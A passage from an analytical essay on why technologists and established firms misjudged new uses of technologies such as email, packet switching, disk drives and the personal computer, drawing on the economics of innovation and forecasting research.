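Email was a bigger surprise, but not a new idea. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) dates the first email program to August 1965, when users of MIT's time-sharing system could leave messages for each other on the same computer. Ray Tomlinson of BBN extended this to the network in 1971 by combining a mail program with one that copied files between machines. By one colleague's account, he and Dan Murphy had regularly left each other notes while working alternate twelve-hour shifts on one computer.

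The network's planners did consider email. Feinler and Vittal list message service among five reasons for building the network in the plan of October 1967, along with sharing loads, data and programs, and logging in remotely. They cite a retrospective that Roberts published in 1986, but his original conference paper, *Multiple Computer Networks and Intercomputer Communication* (1967), confirms that he had considered messages between people. He called them "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Hardy points out that Licklider's early papers on networks don't mention email, but he goes too far in arguing that the planners never considered it. History of Computer Communications reports that Roberts believed email would be important, which must describe a later opinion or a more flattering recollection.

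Roberts had thought of the right use, mail, and dismissed it, even though people at MIT had been sending each other mail for two years. The replacement effect, a firm's weaker incentive to introduce something that displaces its existing profits, can't explain his mistake, because he had no telephone business or mainframe sales to protect. A more likely reason is that he was planning a scientific network and judged each use by what it would do for computation.

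His mistake did very little harm, because the ARPANET would carry any data that its users' programs sent. Tomlinson didn't need anyone to approve a mail service or change the switches. If AT&T had misjudged a use of its telephone network, customers would have had much less freedom to prove it wrong, because they couldn't freely attach other companies' equipment to the lines until a Federal Communications Commission ruling in June 1968.

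### Was email really 75 percent of the traffic?

Histories of the internet often say that email made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic by 1973 or 1974. In July 2020 the historian Thomas Haigh asked the mailing list of SIGCIS (2020), a group of historians of computing, where the figure came from. He had found it in an online timeline that credited an "ARPA study" of 1973. Win Treese traced it to a 2011 article by Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s. The article cited a 1974 study by the engineering organisation MITRE, but Treese could find no details of that study. He also thought it odd that Licklider and Albert Vezza had written at length about email in 1978 without giving the figure.

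Lukasik was in a position to know, and he connected the number with a specific complaint from Pentagon auditors that ARPA had built a communication system, which was another agency's job. But he published the article 37 years after the study, and later versions of the claim differ over what was measured. His article refers to "traffic", while a 2016 Gizmodo article refers to packets.

Email's share of what people did on the network could be much larger than its share of the traffic. Robert Kahn, who had worked on the network at BBN, recalled that email probably accounted for more of people's actions than anything else, even though other activities may have sent more bits. If 75 of every 100 actions were messages of 1,000 characters and the other 25 were file transfers of 60,000 characters, email would make up less than 5 percent of the characters sent. Kahn's account supports the claim that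 email was the most popular use, but no surviving evidence supports the claim that it filled three-quarters of the network's capacity.

The builders forecast much better once they saw how people were using the systems. Living Internet quotes two ARPANET researchers, Myer and Dodds, who wrote in 1976 that messages over computer networks could change communication "in all sectors of our society". In its 1978 final report on the network, BBN predicted that network mail would sweep the country. Both predictions came true, and the people who made them had been using email every day.

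### Forecasts that came true

The best-known successful forecast is Licklider and Taylor's *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). Both men had run ARPA's computing office, and they published the article the year before the ARPANET opened. They argued that people communicate by comparing mental models of a subject, and that a computer could help by letting them look at the same model and change it together. They also predicted communities formed around shared interests instead of location, and subscriptions to services such as investment guidance, tax advice and announcements of cultural events.

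Licklider and Taylor had evidence for their prediction of online communities, because they had watched groups form around time-sharing systems. Their predictions about what computers would replace were weaker. They wrote that people would not send letters and would seldom make telephone calls, but first-class mail in the United States kept growing until about 2001, and Americans also made many more calls. They also predicted, perhaps as a joke, that unemployment would disappear forever because the whole world would take up debugging programs, as Technics History notes.

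Paul Baran, who invented packet switching at RAND, described online shopping in a talk to the American Marketing Association in December 1966. He told *Wired* in 2001 that he had imagined a department store on a television screen. A customer who wanted a drill would choose hardware, then tools, and could call up an independent evaluation before deciding between two models. This closely matches how people buy a drill on the web, although it rests on his own summary 35 years later. Greenberger had predicted catalogue shopping from home in 1964.

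An investor who acted on such ideas too soon could still have lost a fortune, as Knight-Ridder did with Viewtron. Baran set his scene in the year 2000, which was about right.

These successes came from people close to the new systems, but so did Roberts's dismissal of email and GE's 75 percent. The builders seem to have been better than the incumbents at predicting that people would want the systems, but not much better at predicting which uses would matter most. Even that advantage may be partly an illusion, since historians write far more about the people who backed the ARPANET than about those who backed systems that failed. Xerox's research centre, PARC, also built an office system that moved work automatically among minicomputers. Technics History reports that the system collapsed because coordinating the machines was too complicated. Taylor, who was at PARC by then, backed the Alto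 instead.

### Why unbiased forecasters miss uses too

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that the uses of a major invention are hard to foresee, even for capable people with no reason to deceive themselves. New technologies usually arrive in a primitive form, so people judge them by what they can do at the time. Inventors often have one narrow problem in mind. The makers of early steam engines, for example, wanted to pump water out of mines. And an invention's value may depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. Rosenberg's best example is the laser, which lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to patent because they saw no use for it in telephones. It became essential to the telephone network after optical fibre was developed.

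Even an unbiased forecaster can be confident that a technology will find some major use and still be unlikely to name one correctly. Suppose that a technology has 20 possible major uses, that each depends on three further inventions of its own, and that each invention independently has an even chance of arriving within ten years. A forecaster who names one use then has a 12.5 percent chance of being right (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), although the chance that at least one of the 20 arrives is about 93 percent (1 − 0.875²⁰).

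Email depended on developments of this kind. When ARPA conceived the network in the mid-1960s, its sites shared almost no hardware or operating software. Then DEC's PDP-10, released in 1968, became the favourite machine of academic laboratories, and BBN gave the other ARPA sites a free operating system for it called Tenex. Technics History explains that Tomlinson's mail program went out with Tenex in 1972, so a large share of the network's users had it almost at once. The spread of similar machines also weakened the original argument for the ARPANET, because researchers had less need to run their programs on someone else's computer. The network's planners could not have known in 1967 how popular the PDP-10 would become.

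Users also have to do some of the inventing before a general-purpose technology is useful to them, which economists call co-invention. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) examines large organisations that could replace mainframes with networks of smaller computers. The cost of redesigning their own software and procedures held many of them back, even when the new machines were attractive. A forecaster who knows the price and speed of a new computer therefore still lacks information about the changes its users would have to make, and that information is spread across thousands of separate organisations.

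Sometimes users invent the product. In *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process* (1976), Eric von Hippel traced the origins of 111 improvements to four kinds of laboratory instrument and found that users had built and tested about 80 percent of the significant ones before any manufacturer did. Scientists are unusually able to build their own equipment, so the share is surely lower for most products. But early computer users had much the same ability, and programs are easier to modify than laboratory instruments.

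### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Several researchers have scored whole sets of old forecasts instead of picking famous ones. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Judges decided that fewer than half had come true in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying components.

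One item on the list, home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world, shows how hard scoring can be. By 2000 many homes had a computer that communicated, but very few had one that ran the household. Ken Olsen said that running the household was the use he had been dismissing in 1977.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts to see which were associated with accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasts in government documents were about as accurate as others. Forecasters were as likely to expect things too early as too late, which is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate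 technology.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, which agrees with Albright. Both men worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful.

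Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned scores for three science-fiction writers who had also made serious predictions. He published them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022):

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, excluding ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
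| Robert Heinlein | 4 | 41 | 7 | 9% |

For *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022), the engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked those whose predictions were old enough to judge. All of them did poorly. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about 7 percent accurate, whereas Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent. Luu found that people with detailed knowledge of a field did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, but this comparison is less reliable because he picked the successful forecasters from memory.

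The same man's hit rate was 7 percent in one assessment and 86 percent in another, so the result depends heavily on the judge. Judges can score vague predictions generously, and easy predictions raise the hit rate, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. The agreement between Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's is more informative, because in each study the same judges scored predictions in different fields.

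Even so, these studies mostly measure whether a technology appeared, and only occasionally what people did with it. Forecasts about computing do well in them largely because chips improved steadily. GE's managers could have predicted the price of a transistor perfectly and still been wrong about the computer utility. None of the studies compares incumbents with newcomers on the same questions, so the cases are the best evidence available on whether newcomers forecast better.

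### Asking people who already have the problem

When MIT was considering a large time-sharing system in the early 1960s, its president proposed a market survey of the university's computer users. McCarthy refused to do it, comparing it to establishing the need for steam shovels by surveying ditch diggers. He was right that people can't easily report a demand for something they have never used. But a manufacturer who followed his reasoning could rely only on the inventor's confidence, and inventors are often confident about ideas that fail.

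As a middle course, von Hippel proposed studying lead users, people who have a need well before most of the market and would gain a lot from meeting it. Because they can't wait for a product, they have often built a rough version themselves. *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (2002), by Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, compared five funded product ideas that the manufacturer 3M got from lead users with 42 that came from its usual methods in the same divisions. Projected annual sales after five years averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the others.

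These sales figures were forecasts by 3M's managers. The lead-user method is meant to avoid bad forecasts, but its apparent success rests mainly on these forecasts, and people who had worked on the lead-user projects may have been especially hopeful. Five ideas is a tiny sample, and 3M didn't assign its teams to the two methods at random. The study is decent evidence that talking to lead users produces more ambitious products, but weaker evidence that it predicts what customers will buy.

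The history of computing gives some support to the method. MIT programmers were sending each other messages in 1965, and anyone who had studied them would have had a better idea of what a network was for than Roberts had in 1967. But a company has to find the right lead users. PARC's researchers were years ahead of everyone else in office computing, but a firm would have been more likely to discover the spreadsheet by studying accountants.

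## Which features of established firms led them to misjudge new uses?

Larry Roberts dismissed email even though he had no older business to protect, so people outside established firms can also misjudge new uses. Being established may still lead firms to make additional errors. Researchers have blamed five features of these firms: they listen to their existing customers, they earn profits that a new product would displace, their engineers think in terms of the existing design, their old and new businesses have to share assets such as a reputation, and the law limits what they may sell.

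These explanations make different predictions. If a firm listened too closely to its customers, its own documents should contain low estimates of the new use. If it was protecting profits or obeying a court order, it would have held back even if its estimates were accurate.

### Listening to present customers

Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued in 1995 that well-run companies miss new markets because they pay close attention to their existing customers. Their evidence came mainly from the hard disk drive industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen compares the industry to the fruit flies that geneticists study, because its generations are so short.

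In the late 1970s, drive makers sold 14-inch disks to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted 300 to 400 megabytes. New firms began to offer 8-inch drives that held only 10 to 40 megabytes and cost more per megabyte. Mainframe manufacturers had no use for them, but minicomputer makers did, because the drives' small physical size mattered more to them. Two-thirds of the established drive makers never sold an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late. The small drives kept improving until they were good enough for mainframes too.

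The established firms usually had the technology. By early 1985 Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch prototypes. Its marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who wanted more capacity in the size they already used. Seagate lowered its sales estimates and shelved the project. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker then founded Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. Seagate had asked desktop manufacturers about a product whose best customers made portables. Its lower estimates are good evidence that it misjudged how the drives would be used, because they came before the outcome and we know the company's reason for them.

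Christensen's survival figures are less convincing, because most newcomers failed too. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all except IBM had failed or been bought by 1995. Of the 129 firms that entered the industry in those years, 109 also failed. The rates are 94 percent for the incumbents and 84 percent for the newcomers, and the incumbents had more years in which to fail.

### How well does Christensen's theory fit his own examples?

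Christensen developed this work into a theory of disruptive innovation. A newcomer starts with a simpler or cheaper product that an incumbent's best customers don't want, and improves it until it takes over the main market. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports. They asked experts on each industry about four elements of the theory, and did not mention disruption until the end of the interview:

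| Element | Cases (of 77) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Christensen and Michael Raynor chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so a random sample would probably fit it even less well. But the 9 percent is low mainly because customers rarely had more performance than they needed. No more than 17 cases could have had all four elements, and if the elements were statistically independent, only four or five would have. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls the researchers' reading of the theory very literal and urges more caution in interpreting the counts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*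 says there were 79 experts, so most cases had only one expert judging them.

The figure most relevant to misjudged uses is the 47 cases in which incumbents could have responded but didn't. Such failures are common among Christensen's examples, but the figure doesn't separate cases where managers failed to see the new use from cases where they saw it and held back.

The historian Jill Lepore had already attacked Christensen's theory in *The Disruption Machine*, a *New Yorker* article whose sources she lists in *A Note about Sources* (Lepore, 2014). According to Slate (2014), the strongest part was her rereading of Christensen's cases. Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a typical victim, was still a leading company. It lost some years of sales in a new market because its forecast about portables was wrong, but it survived because it could enter the market once the opportunity was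 obvious.

Lepore also attacked the theory's predictive record. An investment fund based on the theory opened in 2000 and lost 64 percent in less than a year, while the Nasdaq index lost 50 percent. The losses of one fund during a crash are weak evidence. A more instructive case is from 2007, when Christensen, the leading theorist of how firms misjudge new uses, wrongly predicted that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone. He later explained that he had compared it with other phones, when it was really competing with the laptop as a way to use the internet.

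Christensen and Bower also warned that companies were ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives, and that new competitors would displace companies that stayed with 2.5-inch drives. Gary Marks, who ran disk-drive marketing at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. They replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against", but Marks was right. The 1.8-inch drive did sell well for a few years from 2001 in Apple's iPod, a music player that did not exist at the time of the argument. Their theory is a good reason to look beyond present customers, but it doesn't identify which of the many small and inferior products will find a large use.

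### Profits from the old product

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist can have less reason than a newcomer to introduce a better product, even if both predict its success correctly. This is the replacement effect. Suppose that an incumbent earns $100 million from its old product. A new product that makes the old one obsolete would earn $140 million for whoever sells it alone, and costs $55 million to develop:

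- The incumbent's profits rise by 140 − 100 = $40 million, which does not cover the cost.
- The newcomer's profits rise by 140 − 0 = $140 million, which easily does.

An established firm that replaces a profitable old product with a new one gains only the difference between the two products' profits. A new entrant would gain the new product's full profit, so the established firm has less reason to switch and may rationally wait.

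Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that waiting is dangerous if a rival is about to act. Suppose the newcomer would share the market, earning $60 million and leaving the incumbent with $50 million. If the incumbent develops the product first and keeps the newcomer out, it earns $140 million, a gain of $90 million. The newcomer would gain only $60 million by entering, so the incumbent now has the stronger incentive. This holds whenever M(new) exceeds the two competitors' combined profits (here 140 > 50 + 60), and it usually does, because competition lowers prices.

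The reply holds only if the incumbent can keep the rival out, perhaps with a patent, and expects the rival to enter. If its managers wrongly believe that nobody else will build the product, they will compare $140 million with $100 million and wait. A wrong forecast about competitors can therefore cause the same delay as a wrong forecast about customers.

Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated how much these incentives mattered for disk drives. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), an early version of the study, uses 23 years of industry reports on 178 firms. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new disk size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. These results agree with Bower and Christensen.

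Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then used this to calculate firms' profits for any given number of competitors. Next, he looked for the development costs that best explained when firms had introduced the new drive, entered the industry or left it. Finally, he simulated how the industry would have developed if incumbents had ignored the sales that their old drives would lose.

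*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) concluded that the replacement effect, in which a firm's new products take sales from its existing ones, explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. An earlier version of the paper attributed at least 51 percent of the gap in timing to this effect. Igami also found that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage in developing the new drives. Much of what looks like bureaucratic slowness may therefore have been incumbents' sensible reluctance to compete with their own products.

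The calculation assumes that managers correctly anticipate, on average, how the market will develop, so it can't measure wrong forecasts directly. If incumbents had badly undervalued the new drives, the method would probably have recorded their reluctance as a high development cost. The estimated cost was low, which is some evidence that incumbents as a group did not greatly misjudge the drives. Seagate may still have done so. Its staff could have been wrong about portables even if they were right that 3.5-inch drives would take sales from the larger ones.

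### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark proposed in 1990 that established firms handle improvements to components well but often miss what they called architectural innovation, a change in how the components fit together. A firm that has made one design for years divides its engineers into groups that match the parts of the machine. The groups learn which questions to ask each other and which to ignore. These habits save time while the design stays the same, but when the arrangement of parts changes, the engineers may not notice the information that matters.

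Henderson and Clark studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In a contact aligner, the stencil that carries the pattern touches the wafer, which damages the stencil. A proximity aligner leaves a tiny gap between them. In 1973 Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half of all contact aligners, added a gap-setting mechanism to its machine. Customers rarely used it because the gap was not accurate enough. When Canon sold a proximity aligner that worked, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Canon had used similar parts, but it had redesigned the mechanism and its connections with the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers also blamed customers for their poor results, an explanation that had often been correct for contact aligners. The company left the industry in 1981.

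IBM's dispute with MIT in 1964 fits this pattern. MIT's programmers wanted hardware that would change how the processor, the memory and the supervisor program worked together. Watts Humphrey remembered Gene Amdahl answering that IBM would just build bigger memories, which would have improved one component without changing how the components worked together.

AT&T is an even better example because its own engineers disagreed about Paul Baran's network. The network used familiar things such as lines, switches and digital codes, but it did not hold a circuit open from one end to the other. AT&T's analogue engineers thought this was absurd, while the digital engineers at Bell Labs understood it. Their different training can explain the disagreement, whereas AT&T's customers, profits and legal limits cannot, because both groups shared them. The comparison depends heavily on Baran's memory, but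 few cases separate one explanation from the others so clearly.

The analogue engineers misjudged what a machine could do, not how people would use it. Architectural habits can still indirectly lead to wrong forecasts of use, when people assume that a machine they think is impossible will have no users.

### When two businesses share one reputation

In theory, a company could avoid all these problems by setting up a separate unit that behaves like a newcomer. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines why this worked for a while at IBM and Microsoft and then stopped working. Henderson had earlier proposed the concept of architectural innovation, but here she and her colleagues look for a different cause.

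Firms usually benefit when two businesses share an asset. Coca-Cola, for example, uses one brand for many drinks. But a firm can't create a second reputation as easily as it can build a second factory when the first doesn't suit a new product. If customers in the old market want reliability and those in the new one want speed, whatever the firm does for one group affects its standing with the other. Bresnahan and colleagues call the resulting costs diseconomies of scope. They expect managers of the two businesses to fight over the shared asset, and they think some conflict will remain however senior management divides control of it.

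IBM built the 4300 to compete with DEC's VAX minicomputers, but it was only partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and cost more than a VAX. Each compromise satisfied some part of IBM, but most customers bought something else. IBM's managers learned from this failure, and when Frank Cary set up the PC unit in 1980, he protected it from the usual committees. Any senior manager could still object, but had to travel to headquarters at short notice, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection, and for a year nobody did.

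Their account also changes the meaning of IBM's low sales forecast for the PC. In it, the unit's managers believed the market was large but were afraid to say so, so they kept the official forecast no higher than the number of IBM computers installed worldwide, just over 200,000. In the popular version, corporate planners cut the team's forecast of a million. The source for the managers' caution is a memoir by Bill Lowe, who led the proposal and had an interest in appearing to have foreseen the PC's success. David Bradley's recollection that the engineers did not appreciate its potential is evidence against Lowe's version. If Lowe was right, IBM's forecast ratio of about 12 partly reflects what his unit thought headquarters would believe. Historians can't assume that a low number in a business plan is what its writers expected.

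Success brought the unit into conflict with the rest of IBM. By 1984 its revenue exceeded $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent. IBM's sales force resented losing commissions to shops that sold PCs to the same customers. The PCjr, a home computer with a widely ridiculed keyboard, sold poorly, although a small firm would have considered its sales a success. Mainframe managers complained that such public failures were damaging IBM's reputation for reliability. The unit lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983 and control of sales to dealers in January 1985.

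After that, IBM's personal computers went through company-wide consultation and usually arrived later than competitors' machines. Compaq, not IBM, sold the first PC with Intel's 32-bit processor. When IBM redesigned the PC as the PS/2, it used a proprietary connection for expansion cards that did not fit older cards. The mainframe division valued the new connection because it would help people reach data on large systems. Few PC buyers wanted that yet, and a group of rivals agreed on a 32-bit connection that still accepted the old cards. Here the conflict did lead to a wrong forecast about use, because the people who now influenced the design expected PC owners to want what mainframe customers wanted.

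### Microsoft and the browser

Microsoft was a newcomer when IBM developed its PC, but by 1994 it was an established firm. About 100 million people used its Windows operating system, while only four to six million used any wide-area network. Microsoft expected that online services would not reach a mass market until fast connections arrived early in the twenty-first century. It was preparing its own service, the Microsoft Network, with standards it would control.

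In April 1994, Microsoft employees formally proposed to senior managers that the company make a web browser. The managers decided to include basic software for connecting to the internet in Windows and leave browsers to other companies. Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, doubted that anyone could make much money from internet applications based on open standards. Brad Silverberg, a fairly senior manager, organised a small group to work secretly on the internet. The group had few resources, so Microsoft was short of experts when Netscape's browser became popular and Gates changed his mind.

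Microsoft then set up a separate group that grew to more than 4,000 people and won most of the browser market. The group's managers wanted as many people as possible to have the browser, including those who didn't buy a new computer, but the managers of Windows at first wanted to offer it only with new PCs, to help sell Windows. The Windows managers also feared that programs would one day run inside the browser and customers would no longer care which operating system they had. Senior management eventually gave control to the Windows side, and many of the managers who had favoured the internet left.

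Bresnahan and colleagues believe this decision kept Microsoft from a larger role in search, online shopping and social networking. They do not call it irrational, since Windows was extremely profitable. Much of their evidence comes from internal emails and memos that an antitrust suit made public, which makes it stronger than most of the evidence about AT&T or DEC. It is much less certain what an independent browser company would have achieved, since Netscape had no Windows business to protect and still lost.

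The conflict over shared assets explains how Microsoft handled the browser after 1995 better than it explains the company's mistake in 1994, before the browser group existed. An earlier draft of *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope* said that the difficulties of IBM and Microsoft did not arise from fear of losing old sales or from inherited ways of seeing the market. That is hard to accept for Microsoft's first decision, because its managers assumed that the company with 100 million users would set the standards, which only a company in that position was likely to assume.

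### The consent decrees of 1956

IBM and AT&T also had legal reasons to stay out of some markets. In January 1956, each settled an antitrust case with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a full trial. AT&T had to limit itself to regulated communications services and the equipment for them, except in work for the federal government. IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent, and process customers' data through a separate subsidiary.

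A ban of this kind would keep a firm from acting, however good its forecasts were. It may also harm the forecasts over time, since a company has little reason to study customers it can't serve. King and Baatartogtokh's experts found similar barriers in other industries. American law schools, for instance, risked losing their accreditation if they taught too many hours online, and American airlines could not compete on price until 1978.

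The decree doesn't explain IBM's decision about time-sharing in 1964. IBM was free to sell MIT a computer with address translation, and later sold such machines. At most, the decree made it less attractive for IBM to run a computer utility itself. The government sued IBM again in 1969, but the company launched the PC while that case was still open.

AT&T had a better excuse, but it did not apply to Baran's proposal, since the decree allowed government work and his network was for the Air Force. The ARPANET offer was legally more doubtful, because a network whose switches were computers might have looked like data processing. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies could sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries, and the decree barred AT&T from doing even that. But in 1974 the commission approved Telenet as a communications carrier, so AT&T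 could probably have won permission for a similar service if it had wanted one.

AT&T's record after the restriction ended suggests that the law was not its main problem. The company was free to sell computers after its 1984 break-up, but it lost heavily on them. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 for more than $7 billion and separated from it five years later.

### Setting the explanations against the cases

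A firm can forecast wrongly because it listens to its present customers or because it thinks in terms of its existing design. The replacement effect and legal limits explain only why a firm might fail to act on a correct forecast. Conflict over shared assets mostly explains poor execution, although at IBM it also distorted what people were willing to forecast and, later, affected whose forecasts counted.

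| Explanation | IBM and time-sharing | AT&T and packet switching | DEC, Xerox, IBM and the personal computer | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present customers | Partly: most customers ran batch jobs, but MIT was a customer too | Weak: computer users were asking for a better service | Good for DEC, whose customers were used to sharing machines, and for Xerox's choice of a word processor | Wrong forecast of use |
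| Replacement effect | No direct evidence | Good, if Baran remembered AT&T's fear of competing with itself correctly | Possible for DEC; weak for IBM, which entered the market | Failure to act |
| Existing design | Good: IBM offered bigger memories instead of a new arrangement | Very good: analogue and digital engineers disagreed | Partly: DEC compared the new machine with a terminal | Wrong forecast, mainly of capability |
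| Shared assets | Weak: one product line had to suit everybody | No direct evidence | Very good for IBM after 1983 | Poor execution; sometimes a wrong forecast |
| Legal limits | Weak | Partly, for the ARPANET but not for Baran's network | Weak | Failure to act |

With five explanations and only three technologies, almost every explanation has some support. Historians also picked these firms because they were known to have done badly. Igami could separate the causes for disk drives because he had records of 178 firms, including many that did well.

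All five explanations also account better for firms that expected or did too little than for firms that expected too much. AT&T vastly overestimated demand for the Picturephone, although hardly any customers were asking for one. The product fit AT&T's existing business well, which may have made managers too confident, but that doesn't explain why they believed a million people would pay for video calls.

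## Which habits of thought led experts to misjudge new uses?

AT&T's errors about the Picturephone and packet switching may have had a common source. The company's planners tended to picture any new device as a replacement for an old one. They could easily picture a videophone replacing the telephone, but Paul Baran's packet-switching network didn't match any part of the system AT&T already had. This habit is one of four that could lead well-informed people, inside or outside an established firm, to misjudge how others would use a technology.

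### Putting the new thing in the old one's place

AT&T was already planning to use digital equipment when Baran met its engineers. Digital repeaters would replace the analogue loading coils that kept speech clear on long lines, and digital multiplexers would replace the analogue equipment that combined many calls on one line. In his 1990 oral history, Baran called this "always a one-for-one conceptual replacement".

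A planner with this habit asks which part the new device replaces, compares how well the two do the old part's job, and assumes that the rest of the system will stay the same. The method is quick and often works. Bell Labs' T1 system, which used existing telephone wires, was a great success. But planners who use this method miss any benefit that appears only when the rest of the system changes too. For example, one digital repeater makes one line cleaner, but digital equipment throughout a network allowed Baran to do without central switches.

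Old requirements can survive in the same way. In the early 1960s Baran sat on a Defense Department committee that reviewed the armed services' plans for message-switching centres. He asked why the switches filled whole rooms, and learned that much of the equipment recorded and stored every message. When he asked why anyone needed to store them, the answer was "we always have in the past". Baran concluded that each office wanted proof that it had sent on any message that later went missing. A network that delivered messages almost at once had little need for such an archive, but an engineer who simply replaced the old switch would have included one anyway.

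In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated a related habit: a method that has worked before can stop people from looking for a better one. He asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. The early problems could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Luchins then gave them jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Most people used the familiar method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) and overlooked the easier one (23 − 3), which people who had skipped the early problems nearly always found. These were puzzles with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a company's planning.

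### Counting only the tasks people already do

In 1879, William Preece, then the British Post Office's electrician, told a House of Commons committee discussing the telephone that Britain had a superabundance of messengers and errand boys. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke embellished the story in a talk around 1970, in which the Post Office's chief engineer says that the Americans need the telephone but the British have plenty of messenger boys. Messenger boys were cheap, so Preece may have been right that a telephone was a poor way to deliver the notes people were already sending, but he wrongly assumed that those notes were all the communication people would want.

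The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. Let E be the number of existing tasks, f the share that the forecaster expects to move to the new technology, a the share that really moves, and N the number of new tasks that people take up because the technology exists:

forecast ratio = (aE + N) ÷ fE

Suppose an office sends 20 notes a day by messenger boy, and a forecaster correctly expects half of them to become telephone calls, for a forecast of 10 calls a day. If people also make 90 calls a day about things they would never have sent a note about, the total is 100, ten times the forecast. Even a forecaster who expected every note to become a call would have predicted only 20. Douglas Hartree's belief that three computers could do all of Britain's calculations also left out the new uses people would find.

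The formula also covers the opposite error, when N is small and a turns out far below f. Americans had about 120 million telephones in 1970. If AT&T's managers thought of the Picturephone as a better telephone, a million sets by 1980 would have seemed a cautious forecast, because it meant replacing fewer than one telephone in a hundred. Even a share that small can be far too high a forecast if hardly anyone wants to switch.

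An experiment on car failures suggests why people leave so little room for uses they haven't thought of. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version with three of the causes removed, so those causes now belonged under the last category, "all other problems". Judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram, that category should have received about 47 percent of the failures, but people gave it about 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

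A list of present tasks is like that diagram, with the future uses missing. The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic could have remembered the missing causes, while some future uses depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Clarke also mentioned the early objection that cars would have limited use because there were no roads outside the cities. Drivers later gave governments a reason to build those roads. A forecaster can leave more room for such changes, but this mostly makes the forecast more uncertain. Anyone who always adds a large allowance for unknown uses will overestimate technologies that find few uses, as the Picturephone did.

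### Treating today's cost as permanent

If the price of a computer halves every two years, one that costs $32,000 today will cost $2,000 in eight years and $1,000 in ten. Suppose that some use of it is worth $2,000 to a customer. Buying the computer for that use makes no sense today, but in eight years the customer would break even. A planner who assumes that the price will stay at $32,000 will reject this use, along with every other use worth less than that.

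Baran's critics said his network would be far too expensive because every node would need a huge computer. They expected him to prove otherwise, so he designed the switching computer on paper and showed that it needed fairly little equipment. According to Electronic Design, he said that analogue engineers couldn't imagine switches fast enough to break up a conversation. The critics were therefore partly wrong about what digital equipment could already do, as well as about how cheap it would become.

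Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) tested how well people can extend a rapidly growing series. In one version, participants saw a pollution index rise from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years and had to estimate its value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

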